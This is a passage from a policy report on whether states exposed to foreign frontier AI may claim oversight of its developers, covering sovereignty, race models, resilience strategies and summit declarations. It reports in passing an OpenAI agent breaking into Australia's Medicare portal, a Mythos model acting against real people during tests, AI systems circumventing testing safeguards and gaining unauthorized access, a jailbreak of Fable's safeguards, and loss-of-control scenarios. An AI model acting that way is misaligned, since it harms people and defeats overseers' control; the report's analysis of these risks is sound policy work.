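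Albanese asked for less when he addressed the General Assembly on 24 September 2026, a day after he disclosed the Medicare intrusion. According to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026), he said that the UN's mission could not be left to the great powers or "subcontracted to the world's richest companies". He promised to amplify the voices of small states and middle powers if Australia won a seat on the Security Council for 2029 and 2030. He was appealing for a voice, but he was also campaigning for the seat. Even if Australia wins the vote in mid-2028, it will not be able to override an American or Chinese veto.

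The Queenslander's *'Only do it together'* (2026) reports that Albanese called the intrusion "unacceptable" and pointed to Australia's own standards. He also said countries could neither ignore nor prevent AI. Australia can adopt domestic standards without anyone's permission, but those standards give it no say in American decisions about what OpenAI may run.

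## The view that exposure gives no right to oversee another state's AI

A critic can accept that frontier AI endangers people abroad and still deny that their governments have any claim on the state where companies build it. How much the critic has to prove depends on what those governments want. Two objections, that regulation is each state's own affair and that exposure would justify far too much oversight, count mainly against a veto. Others, if they succeeded, would rule out even a request for information: that the risk is too speculative, that builders will be careful anyway, that disclosure is dangerous, that foreign overseers are unfit, or that exposed states have already accepted the danger.

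### Regulation as each state's own affair

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the sovereignty argument at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he said Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and other countries should do the same for their own people. Some exposed states agree, including Russia, whose delegate wanted states to decide on controls at the national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

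The argument has merit, even if powerful states can use it as an excuse. American voters pay for American regulation and can remove the people who wrote it, but they can't remove an Australian minister who blocks an American project. Weak states also rely on sovereignty more than strong ones do. If exposure gave every government a right to oversee its neighbours' industries, the United States would be far better able than Kenya to use it.

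But Kratsios's rule protects everyone only if each government can keep its people safe by regulating its own territory. The Medicare intrusion began in the United States, where Australian regulators had no control, and it also affected Australia's sovereignty. Foreigners also find it hard to judge how well American rules protect them. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models. It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

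Sovereignty does rule out a foreign veto, and inspections that the host state has not agreed to. It doesn't rule out a request, because a request isn't coercive, and the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that coercion is what makes intervention unlawful. Nor does a state lose its sovereignty by signing a treaty that admits inspectors. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes a similar answer from the UN official Amandeep Gill, who replied to a US accusation in 2025 that the UN was trying to regulate AI by saying that regulation stays "in sovereign jurisdictions". However, the other state may refuse a request unless something like the no-harm rule applies.

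### A risk too uncertain to support a claim

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, has asked how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of it. Fearon was writing about international security, not the claims of exposed states, but his doubt applies to those claims too. If a government could demand precautions against any disaster it could imagine, it could obstruct any new technology. Multiplying each disaster's probability by its loss doesn't solve this problem, because whoever described the worst disaster would win every argument, however unlikely that disaster was.

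Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger. They also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none. This is a good answer to anyone who takes ignorance about a threat as a reason not to worry, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend on precautions.

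Uncertainty affects the case for requesting information differently from the case for a ban, because the less anyone knows about a risk, the more they can learn by asking. Take the invented project described earlier, which brings the whole world 30 units of benefit but could cause a loss of 1,000. Suppose experts think it equally likely that the chance of failure is 0.1% or 10%. Going ahead without more information would leave the world 20.5 units worse off on average, so the best choice would be to stop and gain nothing. If a test could reveal the true figure, the builder could stop in the dangerous case and go ahead in the safe one, where the world gains 29 units. The average gain would then be 14.5 units, which is the most the test could be worth. Real tests are worth less, because no existing test separates the two cases so cleanly.

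The objection is therefore strongest against demands that would burden the other state most. An exposed state that wants to stop a foreign project indefinitely needs better evidence about loss of control than anyone now has. It needs much less evidence to ask for test results, and no forecast to ask about an intrusion that has already happened.

### Laboratories, arsenals and central banks

An opponent could also argue that AI is only one of many foreign sources of harm. A virus that escapes from a laboratory may kill people in every country, and so may an accidental nuclear war. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, businesses fail in countries whose citizens never voted for an American president. Hardly anyone believes that exposure gives other states a right to oversee laboratories, nuclear arsenals and the Federal Reserve, yet it seems to give them that right if it gives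 them a right to oversee AI.

Central banks are the easiest case to distinguish from frontier AI. Their decisions affect foreigners through markets, and a foreign government can respond with its own interest rates or reserves. It has no comparable defence against an AI system that nobody can shut down. The other two cases are harder to distinguish, because a laboratory accident resembles a loss of control over an AI system quite closely, and nuclear weapons are at least as dangerous as any AI system known to exist.

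A supporter of oversight can answer that states already exchange information about all three activities, without giving one another control over them.

| Activity abroad | Information that many states already give | Power that outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
| Biological laboratories | Notice to the World Health Organization of outbreaks that may become international emergencies, within 24 hours of assessing them | To inspect a laboratory under the Biological Weapons Convention |
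| Nuclear arsenals | Advance notice of missile launches, under a voluntary code | To block a deployment |
| Central banks | Economic data and regular consultations with the International Monetary Fund | To vote on interest rates |

A right to information about frontier AI would therefore not be unusual. The objection is convincing against a right to veto, because a principle that let Vanuatu forbid an American training run would also let it forbid a change in American interest rates. States accepted the duties in the table by treaty or voluntary code, so those duties show what exposed states can reasonably ask for, not what exposure alone entitles them to.

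### Whether the builder's self-interest is enough

One argument is that Americans and Chinese would suffer like everyone else if an AI system escaped human control, so their governments have strong reason to prevent it and other states can leave the matter to them. The conclusion that exposed states need no claim of their own was constructed for this report, but American policy relies on something like its premise. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

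The game-theoretic model by Roussel and colleagues offers a way to test the argument. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A state that pauses stops temporarily to make the technology as safe as possible, and may still win later. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, so it reflects opinion rather than a measurement of the danger.

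A state that wins safely receives 1. A state that loses to a safe rival receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, it makes no difference who wins, and if W is 1, the winner takes everything. Catastrophe gives both states −C. Let p be a state's chance of winning, s its own safety level and r its rival's, with safety equal to 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. Its expected payoff is then:

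p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The question is how large C must be before a state does better by pausing. Let q be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, which is 0.15 divided by σ, a measure of uncertainty about the technology. With s at its racing value of 0.85, the thresholds are:

- against a rival that pauses, C ≥ Wq(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1
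- against a rival that races, C ≥ sWq(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

The table gives the results for a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Chance of winning if both states make the same choice | C at which to pause if the rival pauses | C at which to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Any | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two evenly matched states both race if each puts its own loss below 1.6 times the value of winning safely, although both would do better if both paused. A joint pause is worth 0.5 to each, while a joint race is worth only 0.425 − 0.15C. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the result depends on trust, since each state should do what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever its rival does. A smaller prize makes restraint easier by lowering both thresholds, which fall to 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7.

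A careful leader may not be enough either. Suppose one state has a 90% chance of winning, the other has 10%, and both put C at 2. The leader pauses whatever happens, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning to about 33% and leaves everyone with a 5% risk of catastrophe.

C covers only the loss of the state making the decision. The model has no figure for other countries' losses, so estimating the gap between private and global loss requires an added assumption. Suppose that each of two evenly matched states puts its own loss from a catastrophe at 1, and that the remaining countries would lose a further 10 in total. Each state's own loss is below the threshold of 1.6, so it races. If it also counted the 10, its total of 11 would exceed 8.9, the threshold for pausing even against a racing rival.

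The gap matters less as the disaster gets worse. A government that expected extinction would probably put its own loss well above 8.9, and would then stop without pressure from abroad. In that case the objection is largely right, provided the government sees the danger. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the loss they perceive. They think this has risen since 2023, but conclude that competition still dominates. They also acknowledge that their model treats each nation as a single rational actor, whereas an American president faces elections every four years and may care more about the next election.

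The objection fails for harm that falls mainly abroad, because the model applies only to catastrophes that hit both superpowers. It doesn't cover an agent that disables hospitals in Kenya or reads files in Canberra. Even where self-interest would be enough to restrain a leading state, outsiders can't tell whether that state has understood the risk. Shared danger makes a veto less necessary, but exposed states still have reason to ask what the builder knows.

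### Secrets and the careless rival

Oversight might also do harm by holding back a careful developer while a careless one carried on. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned in 2025 that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that competing hard could help safety, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra work to align its systems. On this view, an Australian veto over American models would make Australians less safe.

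Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American lead would bring safety. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the United States could then impose a safety regime on China without unacceptable consequences and would want to. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. They also do not find that China is obviously racing, at least in public, though American talk of a race may push it to start.

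Part of their argument nevertheless supports the objection. They warn that when several actors can go ahead, the least cautious may determine the outcome for all. A veto that bound only American companies could therefore increase the danger, particularly if the companies it stopped were the careful ones. Equal limits on both leading states would avoid this problem, but only if both agreed to them.

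Disclosure also creates a security risk, because a foreign official who learns how a model works may leak it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A government that took this advice would have strong reasons to keep foreigners out. Even honest disclosure can be dangerous, because in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, on which Roussel and colleagues build, knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely. The thresholds above suggest how. A leader confident of a 90% chance of winning pauses against a racing rival once C reaches 1.0, but if it learned that the rival had drawn level, it would pause only once C reached 8.9.

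This is a good reason to withhold model weights, training methods and detailed comparisons of capability, but not to keep quiet about an intrusion. When OpenAI finally wrote to Services Australia, the most useful part of its email described a weakness in Australia's own portal, which the agency needed to know about before someone else found it.

The developers, who have the most to lose from leaks, have asked for some exchange of information. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called for rapid incident reporting and for secure channels to inform governments of new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the companies' leaders as pleading for controls. They presumably want to influence the design of those controls,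 but their proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that any disclosure is too dangerous.

### Incompetent or self-interested overseers

Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was subject to "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Common Dreams. The underlying worry is reasonable, because few governments employ anyone who could evaluate a frontier model. Britain does, but its institute still gave a model uncontrolled access to real people. A government with such experts may also have AI companies that want to catch up, so a French inspector at OpenAI might learn something useful to Mistral.

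Russia makes the same accusation against different governments. Its UN mission says Western states want to entrench their lead in AI and would use their influence in the Security Council to impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, according to РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Whatever Russia's motives, an international overseer could protect the leaders' commercial position as easily as undermine it.

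Suspicion of commercial motives is also a reason not to leave oversight to the leading state. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that in September 2026 American officials and AI executives asked the G20 countries not to regulate AI because doing so could hurt American business. If a financial stake disqualifies France from judging OpenAI, it seems to disqualify the United States too. A joint body could reduce this problem by pooling scarce experts, barring them from working for competitors, and sending governments its conclusions without the technical data behind them.

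Until such a body exists, the objection gives a leading state fair grounds to refuse particular inspectors, and it is a strong argument against giving each of some 190 governments a veto. It is a much weaker argument against incident reports, which a government can use if it has enough skill to repair its own systems. Services Australia, for example, had enough skill to confirm the weakness in its portal.

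### Whether customers have accepted the risk

A last objection, also constructed for this report, is that countries that buy American models and benefit from them have accepted the danger. The nearest official statement, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, is milder, urging governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, presented it in June. A government could endorse the declaration without giving up its right to complain about an accident.

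The objection has some force when a model is sold as a product. Suppose a hospital buys a model after reading the developer's test results, when it could have bought another or none. If the model then makes the kind of mistake the tests revealed, the hospital's government can hardly complain that foreigners imposed the risk. A country that benefits greatly from a model might also fairly pay part of the cost of making it safe.

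None of this applies to the Medicare intrusion. The agent ran on an internal model that Australians could not buy, and paying for ChatGPT does not mean accepting the risks of OpenAI's experiments.

Acceptance also means little without a real alternative. Two days before he presented the declaration, Helberg (2026) argued in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that countries should not build their own computers, data and models, because copying what already exists would keep them a generation behind. A government that takes this advice has to use foreign models or do without, which somewhat weakens its defences. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the similar idea that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

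A buyer who freely chooses a product consents only to the risks they knew about. A leading state that relied on its customers' consent would have to show that they had seen the test results and the record of what had gone wrong. For released models, this objection therefore supports the request for information.

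## The view that asking for safety is the wrong strategy

Some people accept that foreign AI endangers exposed states and don't dispute these states' right to complain, but think complaining will achieve little. They disagree about what these states should do instead. Some want them to buy access to American models and strengthen defences at home. Others want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, or to join forces to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

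### Access and resilience instead of influence

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues against trying to steer foreign developers. He was writing for AI safety campaigners, who have tried to influence American and Chinese developers through European law, lobbying in middle powers and proposed treaties. Leicht thinks this can't work, because no US government will let other countries dictate its AI policy, and developers that find a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help. He adds that such rules work best when officials settle the details before politicians get interested, and that politicians everywhere are now interested in AI.

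He also thinks the attempt does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as a European import. In his view, campaigners who ask a government to use scarce bargaining power to benefit the whole world also lose influence over domestic policy, where they could be useful.

Leicht wants middle powers to work on resilience to misuse. He expects criminals to target the rich ones, whose governments are less attentive to AI and may adopt defences too late. In his view, European governments cannot respond to such a threat by regulating the models, as the US government could, so they would have to pay for defences. He wants them to develop defensive technology before the attacks it protects against become common, and to present it as part of national rearmament. In an interview with Reed (2026), he adds that middle powers should make themselves necessary to the American AI industry,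 for example by supplying advanced components or hosting data centres in return for access to models.

Leicht's argument does not assume that a catastrophe is unlikely. In a footnote, he allows that reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, might be a small state's first national priority, and answers only that nobody has got very far in persuading governments of this. His argument therefore depends partly on what governments currently believe, and it would be much weaker if several of them became convinced that extinction was a serious possibility. He also accepts that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide. He leaves open the possibility that middle powers could influence development later, from a position of strength.

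The argument also applies less to requests for information than to attempts to change how developers build models. A state that followed Leicht's advice would still want prompt incident reports so that it could repair its own systems.

Leicht's advice suits some exposed states better than others. Anthonio Oladimeji, responding to it, agrees that it fits middle powers with capable institutions, but says that countries like Nigeria must first get into the discussion before others set the rules. Hospitals in Nigeria need protection as much as those in the Netherlands, but Nigeria has no bargaining asset comparable to ASML, the Dutch company that Chatham House describes as the world's only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips.

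### How secure access is

Access matters for safety because a model that can find weaknesses for an attacker can also find them for a defender. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the United States issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend both. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

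Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

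The order was not aimed at America's allies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) calls their loss of access "mere collateral damage" of domestic policy. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but British users lost access to the model like everyone else.

American organisations got Mythos back first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government approved its return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with officials. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been negotiating for access since late May. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA eventually received Mythos 5 but not the newer version 5.1. The British institute reportedly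 lacked 5.1 too.

The US government, by contrast, had more oversight after the dispute. Anthropic promised American agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious ways around the safeguards, and computing power for tests. Exposed states would like much the same, but none of them can switch the models off, a power that presumably helped Washington obtain these promises.

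Leicht's strategy therefore has the weakness he finds in safety requests, because it relies on an American government that allies can't control. He acknowledges this. In *Cut Off*, a month before the order, he warned that access would become "scarce and selective", and after it he concluded that no ally could truly rely on American frontier AI. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends combining import deals with less capable models under national control. A model some months behind the frontier could still find many of the flaws in a hospital's computers, but attackers with better models would have those months to find the rest.

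Being part of the American supply chain may also limit what a state can do about safety. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would bar signatories of Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and the letter may never have gone out. But Brookings considers the wording broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China. If so, it might also cover a group of middle powers that demanded safety checks on American models.

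The research organisation Forethought proposes that middle powers use the same bargaining power to seek both access and restraint. They would first offer chips, data centres and diplomatic support in return for access, and be ready to turn to China if the United States refused. If the United States then seemed likely to dominate the world, they would demand a slowdown and a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush them. Forethought worries mainly about American domination, but a slowdown could also leave more time to prevent a loss of control. It warns that middle powers' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. States that put off their safety demands until they are stronger, as Leicht suggests, may therefore have less to bargain with.

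### Building frontier models together

*Access is Not Safety*, written by Sophia Hatz and Rafael Andersson Lipcsey for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, responds to the focus on access. Europe wanted Mythos 5 for its defences in June 2026, and in July the same model acted against real people and organisations during the British tests. Customers have no say in what behaviour a developer rewards in training or how the developer contains a model during tests. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey therefore propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models in a multinational partnership.

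The idea comes from a longer memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They estimate that the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, so no mid-sized economy can expect to reach the frontier alone. These economies have a better chance together, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the two leading states. Data centres in several countries can also share a single training run, although, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest models.

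Leicht estimates that such a project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, according to Brookings. The chips would have to come from Nvidia, an American company, so the US government could block the sale. Leicht suggests that the partners could respond by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that American chip production needs. But he doubts that governments will ever pay for the project, and proposes access deals as a fallback.

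Even a successful partnership would control only its own models. It could not stop an OpenAI agent from breaking into a Swedish hospital, or prevent a loss of control in California or Beijing. So Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's objection to access also applies to their own proposal. The partnership would still have some value for safety, because its members would have a defensive model that Washington could not switch off, and experts who knew enough about frontier training to question American and Chinese claims.

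The partnership would also add another developer to the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is behind must fear catastrophe more before it will pause, and the partnership would start well behind. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that it would not be "safety-leaning by default", but think governments could free it from the short-term competition between private companies. That would be difficult in Leicht's version, which copies the structure of the leading laboratories because there is no time to try anything else. Countries outside the partnership would face one more source of danger, and could ask its members for the same safety checks those members now want from the United States.

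### A coalition to stop superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, makes a more drastic proposal. It builds on an earlier paper, *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, which predicts that a race to superintelligence would end in one of three ways: one state dominates all others, humanity permanently loses control, or the great powers go to war. A middle power that sides with a leading state makes what the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager", betting that its patron will win the race, keep control of the technology and avoid a devastating war. Even then, only the patron's goodwill would protect the ally. If this is right, neither better incident reports nor guaranteed access would be nearly enough.

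The middle powers' proposed agreement would press states to accept inspection and limits that others have designed. It would not need the United States and China to sign, and would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, offers one design for such inspection and limits. It would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades.

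Members would then control exports of AI-related hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would agree in advance which kinds of research were too dangerous and what penalty each would bring. Penalties would rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. They would act together so that the offender could not easily single out one of them for retaliation. The hope is that each new member would make it harder to stay outside, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

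The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have around 30% of world output but less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or a group of large developing countries to meet the population threshold. The threshold would therefore give populous states with no chip industry bargaining power that access deals don't give them.

Much of the pressure would still have to come from the few places that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That control may not last, because the leading states can build more of the supply chain at home. The coalition would be most effective early on, when the fewest governments are convinced of the danger. Its designers also warn that a superpower close to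 superintelligence might accept even complete isolation for a chance of victory.

Leicht calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to change the leading states' behaviour, but thinks it could not win support. Members would have no way to back out gradually, and each could gain a great deal by defecting. The United States could offer a member exemptions from export controls, or threaten to withdraw military protection. Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but concede that only governments deeply convinced of the danger would hold firm.

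The self-defence clause is the weakest part of the design. The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States disagree about whether this includes an imminent attack, and training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. Members could not remove a non-member's legal protection by agreeing among themselves. They would also struggle to show that a loss of control was imminent when scientists can't give its probability. A strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start the war that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

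### Influence against resilience

Whether a government should campaign for safety abroad or build its own resilience depends on how much influence it has and how far resilience would protect it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state expects to lose 10 units to intrusions and misuse, and that a resilience programme would halve this loss. The state also faces a 5% chance of a worldwide loss of control, in which it would lose 1,000 units. For the same money, it could campaign for precautions abroad that would cut that chance to 1%. The programme would save 5 units on average and a successful campaign would save 40, so the campaign is the better choice if its chance of success is above 12.5%. If resilience also reduced the damage from a loss of control by a tenth, the programme would save 10 units, and the campaign's chance of success would have to be above 25%.

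If a government put the risk at 0.5% and thought the campaign could cut it to 0.1%, it would gain only 4 units from success, so it should choose resilience even if the campaign were certain to work. If the risk were the original 5% and fifty similar states shared the cost of the campaign equally, each would give up only a fiftieth of its resilience programme, and a chance of success above 0.25% would be enough to justify joining. This is the best argument for acting together, although each state would do better still if the other forty-nine paid the whole cost.

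The events of 2026 are better evidence about single governments than about coalitions. Allies could not keep their access to Mythos, but they did not try jointly withholding chipmaking equipment, so what they could have obtained that way is unknown. Leicht may be right that allies will never take that step together.

Resilience is useful against the kind of harm seen so far. Better security could have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, and a hospital that can run without its network can survive an attack on that network. Some of this would also help in a loss of control, because an escaped agent needs computers and passwords to spread. But an agent shut out of Australia could carry on in countries with weaker defences, and no state could protect its people on its own if the rest of the world collapsed. Leicht recommends resilience against misuse and does not claim it would stop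 a superintelligence. For that danger, his case against asking for safety depends almost entirely on the claim that exposed states have no influence worth using.

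## What governments have asked of foreign developers, 2023 to 2026

Governments had been making joint requests of foreign developers for more than two years when Leicht argued in January 2026 against trying to steer those developers. Most of the requests were mild, and the United States itself had signed several. The requests became more demanding in September 2026, after that summer's intrusions.

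The wording of an appeal affects what a government can do with it later. The government can claim a right, by holding that someone owes its people a precaution or an answer because they are at risk, or it can make a request. The reasons for a request may be equally good, but the other side can turn it down without breaking a duty.

### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Computer Weekly reported that all 28 governments present, including both leading states, signed the resulting declaration, as did the European Union. According to the UK government, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were among the countries that endorsed it, and the signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They described many of the risks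 of AI as "inherently international in nature". They concluded from this only that they should cooperate, though a country that built no frontier AI could also have argued that the builders owed it something.

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But they only encouraged the sharing of information, asking "all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities, according to the text reproduced by IT-Online. A developer could satisfy this by publishing a plan, without revealing any test results or accidents, and could decide for itself how much transparency was appropriate in its context.

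The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced separate texts by leaders, ministers and companies. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The signatories called for closer cooperation on "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity" in the text published by the UK government, but asked developers for no particular measure. They also agreed to link their public AI safety institutes in a network, whose members, the UK government said, would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and monitor safety incidents. A government without an institute would learn from the network only what its members chose to pass on.

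Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories, which do not include China, although it had signed at Bletchley. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight. But they treated outside evaluation mainly as a task for the government of the country where a model is developed. Under that approach, the US government would be responsible for the testing of American models, and the Australian and Kenyan governments would have no part in it.

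Sixteen companies, later twenty, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set limits beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks within those limits. No later text contains a firmer promise to stop. But each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has reached them. The companies also promised to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. OpenAI could therefore keep this promise by informing only the United States government.

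France shifted the focus of the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to investment and adoption. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained no specific safety request to frontier developers. The United States and Britain did not sign, and the British government complained that the statement had too little on national security and too little practical detail on global governance. At the summit, Norway announced that it was joining a coalition to limit AI's environmental impact (Norwegian government, *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*, 2025). Nineteen months later, it helped to start a much more demanding appeal.

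Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including both leading states, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 about access to AI, skills and economic growth. They relied on voluntary measures for safety. The companies made separate commitments there on data about how people use AI and on testing in more languages. Governments were therefore asking less of developers in early 2026 than in 2024, partly because of the hosts' priorities and partly because the summits had grown to include many countries that worried more about missing the benefits of AI than about a loss of control.

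### What non-leading states told the Security Council

Britain chaired the Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023. Its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that governments urgently needed to shape global governance of the technology because AI crosses borders. UN secretary-general António Guterres recalled at the Council's December 2024 debate that some states had wanted a new UN body to govern AI by July 2023.

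In that later debate, Switzerland came close to making a claim against the leading states, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). The Swiss delegate said that the countries at the forefront of AI development were members of the Council and that "they have a special responsibility", but he did not say to whom. He then asked for an inclusive discussion of AI governance, which would give other states a voice but would not require the leading states to share any particular information or take any particular precaution.

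Ecuador's foreign minister hoped that geopolitical conflict would not prevent the eventual creation of a body to regulate the "physical products that make up artificial intelligence", presumably chips and other hardware. Mozambique's foreign minister wanted legally binding standards for AI in armed conflict and for misuse that undermines states' sovereignty, which would not cover an accident at a private laboratory in California. Much of the debate concerned weapons, disinformation and unequal access, and speakers gave relatively little attention to the danger of developers failing to control their own systems.

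The most forceful complaints came in September 2025. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled what slavery and gunpowder had done to Africans, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*. He called for global rules to limit the consequences of "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power" over everyone else. Kabba objected to the power itself, which is close to the republican argument about domination. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, objected to imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it, saying that Africa rejected becoming a "lab rat" for testing such technologies.

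Neither minister's complaint included a specific demand, such as a test, a report or an inspection. Panama's foreign minister asked for an international regulatory framework that would ensure transparency, but the UN's summary does not specify what developers would have to disclose. The clearest request for verification came from an invited expert, Yoshua Bengio, who told the Council that countries that do not trust each other will need technical means of checking any agreement on AI (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, automatic transcript).

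### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In mid-September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms manufacturers. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). Norway could step in at an arms factory on its own soil, but it has no such authority over an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

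On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal signed by leaders from several continents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders first described how AI systems had that year been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They then made one request to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to the members of the UN.

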